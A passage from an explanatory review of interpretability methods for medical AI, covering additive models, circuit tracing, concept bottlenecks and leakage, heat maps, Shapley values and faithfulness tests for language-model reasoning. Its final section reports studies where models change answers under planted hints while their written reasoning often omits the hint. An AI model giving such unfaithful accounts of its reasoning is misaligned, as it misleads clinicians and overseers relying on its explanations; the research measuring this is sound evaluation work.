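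The constant of about −2.2 gives a 10% probability of death when every other term is zero. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the score, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both would score at least −0.85, a probability of about 30%. The pairwise terms let the effect of one feature depend on another. For example, risk rose with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest.

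According to one of the graphs, asthma lowered the risk of death. This pattern had already appeared in a mid-1990s project that aimed to admit high-risk pneumonia patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but another model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

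This relation is easy to read and true of the data, but using it to guide treatment would be dangerous. A hospital that followed it might send home patients like those who had survived because of intensive care. The model predicts who dies given the care they received, but the hospital needs to know who would die without the extra care. Records contain little evidence about that when doctors usually gave these patients the extra care.

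The 1990s team chose logistic regression, a simpler additive model, over the neural networks. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but was more worried about similar patterns it couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

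In the additive model, a developer can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. Deleting the term only partly corrects the model, because asthma then has no effect on the predicted risk even though it makes untreated pneumonia much more dangerous. A developer who redraws the graph has to use medical knowledge to set its height. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk, which the earlier project had not noticed. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

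Doctors can notice such terms because their direction is surprising. If good treatment had only weakened the effect of a known risk factor, the graph would have looked normal and the error would have been much harder to spot.

Additive models also become harder to read as they grow. The same team built one with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. That was too many terms to study, so the team looked at the six that contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. For one high-risk patient, all six were drugs, including several for cancer, which suggested that the cancer was not responding to treatment. That conclusion came from medical knowledge, because the model contained only the association between the drugs and readmission.

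### Tracing features through a language model

A language model learns its own features and combines them over many layers, so there is no set of graphs to read. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to reconstruct some of these relations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which works on one prompt at a time:

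1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks of units in the model's layers. It works like a sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of 30 million features for Haiku, but it predicts what a block will output instead of rebuilding the activations it receives.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active. Add error terms to cover the difference between the imitation and the real model.
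3. Hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one word to another.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the contributions simply add up.
5. Remove features and connections that have little influence on the answer, then group similar features by hand.

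The result is a diagram called an attribution graph. In one example, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

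Features that respond to discussions of preeclampsia were active, although the prompt did not contain the word. In the graph, the pregnancy features contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features made the two answers more likely. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing explanation for the symptoms, were also active.

The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model by suppressing the preeclampsia features. Features for the associated symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This switch to a symptom of the competing diagnosis is much better evidence that the preeclampsia features had led to the original answer than just any change would have been, because suppressing features can disrupt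 a model in many ways. The test doesn't confirm the earlier links in the graph, such as the one from blood pressure to preeclampsia.

Other medical examples were less clear. One prompt described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model asked about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the ankle swelling and breathlessness, as a doctor would expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also contributed to the answer but received only weak input from any symptom. The team couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. It concluded that the model often uses many rules of thumb at once, some more clinically sound than others.

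### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even these cover only a small part of what the model was doing. Some of the rest is missing for technical reasons:

- The imitation is imperfect. For Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the imitation running by itself chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, although the test excluded easy ones. Error terms make the numbers match for a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them.
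- The graphs do not explain attention. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connected the answer "B" to features that were active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model had identified that option. Many medical exam questions have the same format.
- The graphs normally include only active features. If a normal test result rules out a diagnosis by suppressing its features, the graph may not show this.

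The imitation can also reach the right output through different steps than the original model. A cross-layer transcoder tends to merge steps that the original model performs one after another. In the preeclampsia case, a graph could connect the symptoms directly to the answer even if the model had first identified a diagnosis. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the imitation and to the real model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Their checks on individual graphs were also fairly coarse, because they usually suppressed whole groups of features and reported the layer where this had the largest effect.

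Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method, with tools for small open models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen3. A hospital that buys access to a closed model can't use the method on that model, because tracing requires the model's internal activations.

### Concept bottleneck models

A developer can avoid some of this work by deciding in advance which concepts the model must use. A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages:

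ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first network, g, turns the image x into a list of concept scores ĉ. The second, f, computes the answer ŷ from those scores alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this design to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays. The grade ran from 0 to 3, and radiologists had also scored ten concepts for each image, including bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint. The team compared three ways of training:

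- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the grade from the radiologists' concept scores.
- Sequential training teaches g first, and then teaches f using the scores that g produces.
- Joint training teaches both together, minimising the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ puts little weight on getting the concepts right.

A radiologist who disagrees with a concept score can replace it and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the radiologists' recorded values for the model's. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error (root mean square) from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when all ten concepts were corrected, probably because f was trained on true values.

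In a jointly trained model with λ = 0.01, replacing the concept scores with their true values slightly increased the prediction error. The scores still had names like "bone spur", but f had come to depend on other information in them.

These simulations probably overstate how much a radiologist would help in practice. The corrections came from recorded scores, so nobody had to find the model's mistakes. Radiologists also use the same concepts to assign the grade. Nor does changing a concept score show what treatment would do. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling could help a model predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would not affect the disease.

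The relation between the concepts and the grade was not especially easy to interpret either, because f was a small three-layer neural network. When the team replaced it with a simple weighted sum, corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information that their names do not describe. Suppose a model gives a bone spur a score of 0.7 in mild arthritis and 0.9 in severe arthritis. Both scores count as "present", so the model's accuracy on bone spurs is perfect, but the part of the model that predicts severity from the concept scores can use the difference. A radiologist who confirms the spur by changing 0.7 to 1 will raise the predicted severity, even though she only agreed with the model that the spur was there.

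*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread isn't one of the concepts. The model may then learn to encode any clues about spread in the tumour grade score. A doctor who saw the scores wouldn't know that the recommendation depended on spread, and correcting the tumour grade could change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

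An incomplete list of concepts is one cause of leakage. Others are giving the concepts too little weight in training and using scores that can hold more detail than the original labels. Parisini and colleagues measure the leakage in concept i as:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer y. Knowing the true concept reduces that uncertainty by I(cᵢ, y), and knowing the model's score for the concept reduces it by I(ĉᵢ, y). If the true concept removes 30% of the uncertainty and the score removes 45%, the leakage is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. A companion measure makes the same comparison for the information that concepts carry about one another.

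Leakage can be impossible to detect from ordinary accuracy. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on artificial data, with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and final accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. When they supplied the true concepts, the first model did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, but the second scored 30 percentage points lower than such a classifier. A gap that large is clear evidence of leakage, but a model can still leak even if this test shows no gap.

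Researchers have therefore proposed other tests. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on the true values of the concepts least related to the answer, and another on the model's scores for those concepts. If the second does much better, the scores contain extra information about the answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels between images, so that they carry no information about the image or the answer. If the model still predicts well, its concept layer must be passing on information that didn't come from the labels. Using this test and one with true concept values, the paper found strong leakage in a "label-free" bottleneck, which doesn't require people to label the concepts in each image, and no sign of leakage in the new model it proposed.

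A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and a model called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so there is little reason for its concepts to carry extra information. Developers need to check both that the model uses its concepts and that the concepts don't carry extra information.

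Tests on clinical images give less clear results. In 2025, Parisini and colleagues trained bottleneck models to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant using 18 concepts that describe how a lesion looks. Models with more leakage tended to do worse when the team supplied the true concepts, but the correlation was only 0.49, compared with 0.72 for a dataset of bird photographs. An older leakage measure had a correlation of about zero on the skin images. The newer score is useful for comparing clinical models, but it doesn't replace testing what happens when a doctor corrects a concept.

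Training the two stages separately and passing only a yes or no for each concept reliably prevents leakage. However, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench* that these "hard" bottlenecks often predict the final answer less accurately. This is unsurprising, because f can no longer distinguish a doubtful bone spur from an obvious one.

Even a hard bottleneck doesn't explain how g recognises a concept. Alshami and colleagues used heat maps to measure what share of the evidence for a concept fell inside the part of the image that people had marked for it. The share was consistently low, even in models that predicted concepts accurately. Their images showed birds and everyday objects, but the same could happen in medicine. A network could learn to predict "visible lung edge" whenever it detects a chest drain, and the concept's name would hide this shortcut.

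Bottlenecks can still make some shortcuts less likely. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one type of background in training and a different type in the test. The standard network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species shared each concept, such as a wing colour, so the concept appeared against many backgrounds and g was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

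### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must give up interpretability to be accurate, a trade-off developers often cite to defend opaque models. She makes the strongest claim for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data after it has been carefully prepared.

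Rudin adds that readable models can improve accuracy because people can see faults in the data and fix them. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. The pneumonia model also revealed a fault in its data. Its graph for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, apparently a code for a normal or missing measurement.

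Caruana and colleagues' results mostly support Rudin's view of tabular data. The figures are AUCs, and the last two rows show opaque models that combine many decision trees.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single terms only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
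| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise terms was the most accurate on pneumonia and practically tied for the most accurate on readmission. Logistic regression was less accurate on both, so developers can lose accuracy by choosing a model that is too simple. The comparison covers only two tasks, dates from 2015 and comes from researchers who had helped develop the additive method. It also leaves out another dataset from the 1990s project, on which a neural network had scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

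Test accuracy is also a flawed way to settle this argument. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the misleading asthma relation helped predict which of them died. Removing it would probably lower the model's AUC while making the model safer, so developers who choose between models by AUC alone may reject the correction.

For images, Rudin makes the more modest claim that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested bottlenecks on the knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. Lower figures are better.

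| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The network in the last row is the fairest comparison because it had the same concept labels as the bottleneck models but did not have to base its answer on them. On the knee X-rays, the best bottlenecks matched it. On the birds, even the joint bottleneck's error rate was 3.7 percentage points higher, and the other two were about 8 points higher. The joint bird model also used λ = 0.01, which gives the concepts little weight and makes leakage more likely. Some of its advantage over the other bottlenecks may therefore have come from information outside its named concepts.

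Rudin's claim for images seems to hold when doctors already define the diagnosis by a short list of visible signs, as they do for knee arthritis. It is less convincing when useful information lies outside the list. A bottleneck built from the standard clinical categories for colorectal cancer, for example, would probably have missed much of what Wulczyn and colleagues' network learned. A developer could now add tumour cells next to fat as a concept, but the team found that feature by studying a network without a bottleneck. Rudin accepts opaque models for this kind of discovery, but not as the final product.

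## Heat maps and importance scores for a single prediction

Hospitals can still buy opaque models, and developers often attach a post hoc explanation to each prediction. For an image, the explanation is usually a saliency map, which colours each region by its importance for the prediction. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) reports that many large vendors of chest X-ray software use saliency maps to show clinicians where a finding is. For a table of measurements, such as age and blood results, the explanation is usually a list of importance scores, one for each measurement.

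### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that works on most image networks without retraining them. In the chest X-ray classifier that Chapagai and colleagues studied, the last block of layers produces 1,024 activation maps of 10 by 10 cells. To explain its pneumothorax score, Grad-CAM would proceed as follows:

1. Run the X-ray through the network and keep the activation maps A₁ to A₁₀₂₄ and the score, before the network converts it to a probability.
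2. For each cell of each map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the activation there rose slightly.
3. Average the 100 gradients for each map. This gives the unit's weight for the finding, α.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up all the maps, cell by cell.
5. Set negative totals to zero.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

heat map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄)

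This network only averages each map and multiplies the average by a weight w, so α is w/100 for each unit and the map before step 5 is an exact breakdown of the score. In networks that do more computation after the last maps, α is an approximation.

Step 5 hides any evidence against the finding. The map is also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that such a map could locate a cat but didn't show why the network had called it a "tiger cat". They multiplied the map by a finer one from another method, guided backpropagation, and the result showed the cat's stripes. This combination, Guided Grad-CAM, looks much more informative, but it did badly in later tests.

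### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Importance scores for tables often come from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. Here the players are the patient's features. Let v(S) be the model's prediction when it has only the features in the set S, and let n be the number of features. The score for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

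The sum covers every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction from adding feature i to S. The score is therefore the average change from adding feature i when the features are added in random order.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient with neither of two factors, 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 60% with both. If A is added first, it raises the risk by 20 percentage points, and B then raises it by 30. If B is added first, it raises the risk by 10 points, and A then raises it by 40. A's score is the average of 20 and 40, or 30, and B's is the average of 30 and 10, or 20. The two scores add up to the full 50-point rise.

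The scores hide the interaction between A and B. Separately the factors add 20 and 10 points, so without an interaction a patient with both would have a risk of 40%. The other 20 points arise only when both are present, and the Shapley value gives half of them to each factor. A model with no interaction at all can produce the same scores:

| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Score for A | Score for B |
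|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With interaction | 10% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Without interaction | 10% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 30 | 20 |

A clinician who saw only the scores could not tell these models apart. But for a patient with both factors, removing A lowers the predicted risk by 40 points in the first model and by 30 in the second.

Real models need shortcuts in the calculation, because 46 features form about 70 trillion sets. SHAP, a popular method by Lundberg and Lee, approximates the values. Every patient has some temperature, so SHAP also needs a substitute value to give the model when it treats temperature as "missing". Common substitutes are an average or values from other patients, and the scores depend on which is used. SHAP can also produce heat maps. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*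 used it on X-rays by scoring groups of pixels.

Even an exact score describes only the model, so asthma would still receive a negative score in the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues.

### Randomising the network

A map that explains what a network learned should change when that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the learned weights with random ones, from the output backwards. Grad-CAM passed, as did plain gradient maps, which score each pixel by how fast the output changes with it. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network the team randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

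Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative pixels no longer matched the original. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) found that it also passed on chest X-rays. In that study, a method passed if its original map and the one from the random network were less alike than maps of two different patients usually are. Five of eight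 methods failed on pneumothorax images and two on pneumonia images. Failing is a good reason to distrust a method on similar images, but passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, and such a map can still mark the wrong regions.

### Deleting the regions that a map marks

Deletion tests check whether the prediction depends on the marked regions. Researchers divide the image into patches, remove them in order of importance and record the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important patches first.

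Removing a patch is difficult because a network always needs some input, so something else has to replace the patch. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried four replacements on a classifier of breast MRI scans. The table gives the area under the curve for three of their methods and for deletion in random order. Lower values are better.

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Patch left out of the calculation |
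|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method is clearly better than random order. The black value lay outside the range of the real scans, so the network's confidence probably fell because the image had become so unusual. Leaving patches out of the calculation separates the methods well, but it requires a transformer. A developer could have rejected Grad-CAM after testing only with black patches, or judged it favorably after using only the last column. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may differ for better models.

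Looking at the maps would not have settled the matter, because all the methods that explain a specific class highlighted the lesion in an example with a malignant tumour, yet their deletion scores differed widely. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a similar conflict on chest X-rays. In a test that restores parts of the image, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and a random mask 0.683, although Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused and easier to understand. The paper advises caution about the metric, but the maps may equally have been worse than they looked. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies, found that few standard protocols exist for such tests.

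Maps from newer models that answer questions about images did worse still. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid small patches of chest X-rays one at a time and recorded how much each one changed a model's answer. They compared these changes with the model's attention map, which shows how strongly the model draws on each patch. For three versions of MedGemma and for Qwen3-VL, the correlations were between −0.05 and −0.17, so the highlighted patches tended to matter slightly less than others. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. On a second dataset, the correlations for MedGemma were about 0.06. The sign of MedGemma's correlations thus changed between datasets, but none of the maps was a useful guide to what drove the answer.

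The team ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers as a control, and both passed the comparison with radiologists' outlines. In the insertion test, one of them scored 0.690 when patches were restored in Grad-CAM's order and 0.666 when they were restored in random order, a statistically reliable but very small difference.

### Repeating the explanation

Attacks on saliency methods show that changes to an image too small to see can alter its map considerably, although a clinician would expect nearly identical images to produce similar maps. These changes are deliberate, so they matter more for security than for everyday use.

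Ordinary retraining can also change a heat map. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps from the two copies, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. On pneumothorax images, similarity ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, which scores whole regions. The outputs of two copies of U-Net, a network trained to outline the pneumothorax, scored 0.98.

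The comparison with U-Net is somewhat unfair, because both copies of U-Net had learned to reproduce the same outlines. Two classifiers can reach the same answer from different evidence, in which case faithful heat maps of them should differ. Still, a hospital has a practical problem if a software update moves the highlighted region without changing the diagnosis.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

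The best-known medical results concern whether heat maps mark the right place. Arun and colleagues scored maps on how well they marked the pixels of a finding and no others, with 1 as a perfect score. For comparison, they included a deliberately crude baseline, the average of all the outlines of findings in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
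|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight saliency methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, ignoring the patient's image | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average outline on either task, and XRAI failed the randomisation test on both. So the method that marked the disease best was among those that depended least on what the network had learned. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network specifically to locate findings when their location is needed.

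Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew outlines for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's. Its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose. It did worst on small or irregular findings, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76.2% worse than the radiologists'. But its overlap was 56.1% better than theirs for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

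The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very accurately (AUC 0.969), but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on a device in only 36% of cases. This matters for finding shortcuts, because a map that often fails to mark tubes when the network's task is to detect them may easily miss a tube that influences a pneumothorax score.

These studies date from 2020 and 2021, but the problem remains. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that reads three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none highlighted the core of the lesion. The paper used this network as the baseline for its own method, so these results may understate how well Grad-CAM can work.

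*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, November 2026) tested three networks on 1,345 mammograms with a malignant lesion. The hottest point on the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of non-dense breasts and 44% of dense ones, where cancers are harder to see. Dense breasts in this dataset more often had calcifications, which the maps located poorly. Adjusting for such differences reduced the gap to 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although patients with dense breasts would still have received the less accurate maps.

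A poor location score doesn't show whether the map or the network is at fault. Saporta and colleagues point out that the map may be unfaithful to the network, or it may correctly mark a region that the network should not have used. Jaheen therefore ran two more tests. In 94% to 99% of images, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the cancer score more than removing the least highlighted ones, so the maps contained information about what the networks used. In the second test, filling in the lesion with surrounding tissue had less effect in dense breasts than in others. The networks therefore seem at least partly at fault, because they relied less on the cancer when it was in dense tissue.

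### A correct location and the reason behind it

Lang and colleagues turned to generated images because a heat map can mark the right place without showing what about that place mattered. Grad-CAM has this limitation because step 4 adds up all the units. Suppose a chest drain crosses the edge of a collapsed lung within one cell. A drain unit with weight 2 and activation 3 contributes 6, and so does a lung-edge unit with weight 3 and activation 2. Either contribution alone would give the cell the same colour, so the map can't show whether the network used the drain as a shortcut or detected the disease itself.

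A finer map would help only if the two cues were in different places. It could separate a drain from the lung beside it, but not the size of a heart from its brightness or the sharpness of its outline. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) shows a Grad-CAM map for a patient with an enlarged heart and an implanted pacemaker or defibrillator. The map highlights the heart but not the device. This is mildly reassuring, but such devices usually have leads that run into the heart, so the map doesn't rule out that the leads affect the score. The paper sensibly treats its maps as a source of hypotheses. A developer could test this one by editing the leads out of the X-ray and checking whether the score falls.

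### Maps as a quick check for gross errors

Defenders of saliency maps can accept all this and still make the more modest claim that a map may be useful if it exposes an obvious fault, such as heat on a letter in the corner of an X-ray. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reason* that ordinary accuracy figures can miss such faults when the test images contain the same cue as the training images.

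In an early example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Accuracy on a more balanced test was 82%. Grad-CAM maps showed heat on faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. The team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, and accuracy rose to 90%.

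Successes like this don't show how often maps miss a fault or suggest one that isn't there. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured both by planting shortcuts in training data. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as dependent on the tag if adding the tag to other X-rays changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

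On X-rays with the tag, maps from the network that depended on it resembled an ideal map of the tag, with similarity scores from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. But maps from a network that ignored the tag also scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer could easily have mistaken a sound model for a flawed one. On X-rays without the tag, the maps did not reveal the dependence. When the planted shortcut was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even on images that contained it.

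The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps seem to have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model, even when the team had warned them about possible shortcuts. The only group with a median of 2 had received both the warning and concept scores from TCAV.

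Other evidence is more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc methods may detect shortcuts that nobody suspected. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on pictures in which every car image had a white square in the top left corner. Grad-CAM's hottest point was in that corner for 100% of test images with the square. When the square was absent, the hottest point was still in that corner for 92% of images, compared with 56% for a simpler saliency map. This pattern might alert a developer who had never seen the square, although a mark that is always in the same corner is an unusually easy case.

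Heat maps are a reasonable screening tool for developers, who can look at many images and follow up a suspicion with an experiment. The work is slow because experts have to review large sets of maps by hand (*RoentMod*, 2025). In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Puvol-Antón and colleagues (2025) object that most such reviews go image by image and assume that people can see the shortcut cue. They instead compare maps statistically across a dataset to find suspicious regions.

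A clinician can use a single heat map to judge whether a prediction is wrong only if maps of wrong predictions look different from maps of correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues usually found little difference in how well the two were centred on the chest. Suppose one flag in five is false, and the heat lies on the chest for 95% of correct flags and 93% of false ones. Heat on the chest then lowers the chance that a flag is false only from 20% to 19.7%. Heat elsewhere raises it to 26%, which is a reason to look at the X-ray again but not to dismiss the finding.

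## Written reasons from language models

A heat map marks a region, but the clinician has to guess what about it mattered. A language model can give its reasons for a diagnosis in prose that any clinician can read. Those reasons may be plausible, but it is an open question whether they are also faithful to how the model reached the diagnosis.

A case from *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) helps illustrate the tests. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks, and painkillers don't relieve it. They also have blurred vision, nausea most mornings and occasional spots in front of the eyes. These symptoms are consistent with raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent assessment. The model has to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

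A model that recommends the emergency room can support its answer with three kinds of text:

- Reasoning written before the answer, often called a chain of thought. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so this reasoning can influence the answer. It might go from morning nausea and blurred vision to raised pressure, and from there to the emergency room.
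- A justification written after the answer. This text cannot have produced the answer, although it may still describe correctly what did.
- A citation, such as a guideline that lists these symptoms as warning signs. It is evidence for the recommendation and doesn't describe the model at all.

Clinicians often see only the last two. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) points out that the companies behind the leading models withhold the full reasoning.

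### Adding a hint

The most common test plants an influence and checks whether the model's reasons mention it. For the headache case, it would work as follows:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A neurologist believes self-care is enough."
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the stated reasons mention the neurologist.

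The score is the share of changed answers whose reasons mention the hint. If the hint changed 40 answers and the reasons for 28 of them mentioned it, the score would be 70%.

Models that write long reasoning before they answer do better on this test than models that don't. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason this way. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

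*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. The hint that models acknowledged least often (35.5%) was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

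DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, so its scores across three studies are 39%, 59% and 75%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference from Chen and colleagues. Scores also depend on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh with 68.3% under the main judge, but first with 98.9% under a second method that searched for key phrases before consulting other language models. Researchers have now found that many models leave hints unacknowledged, but a model's score in one study is a poor guide to how it would do in another.

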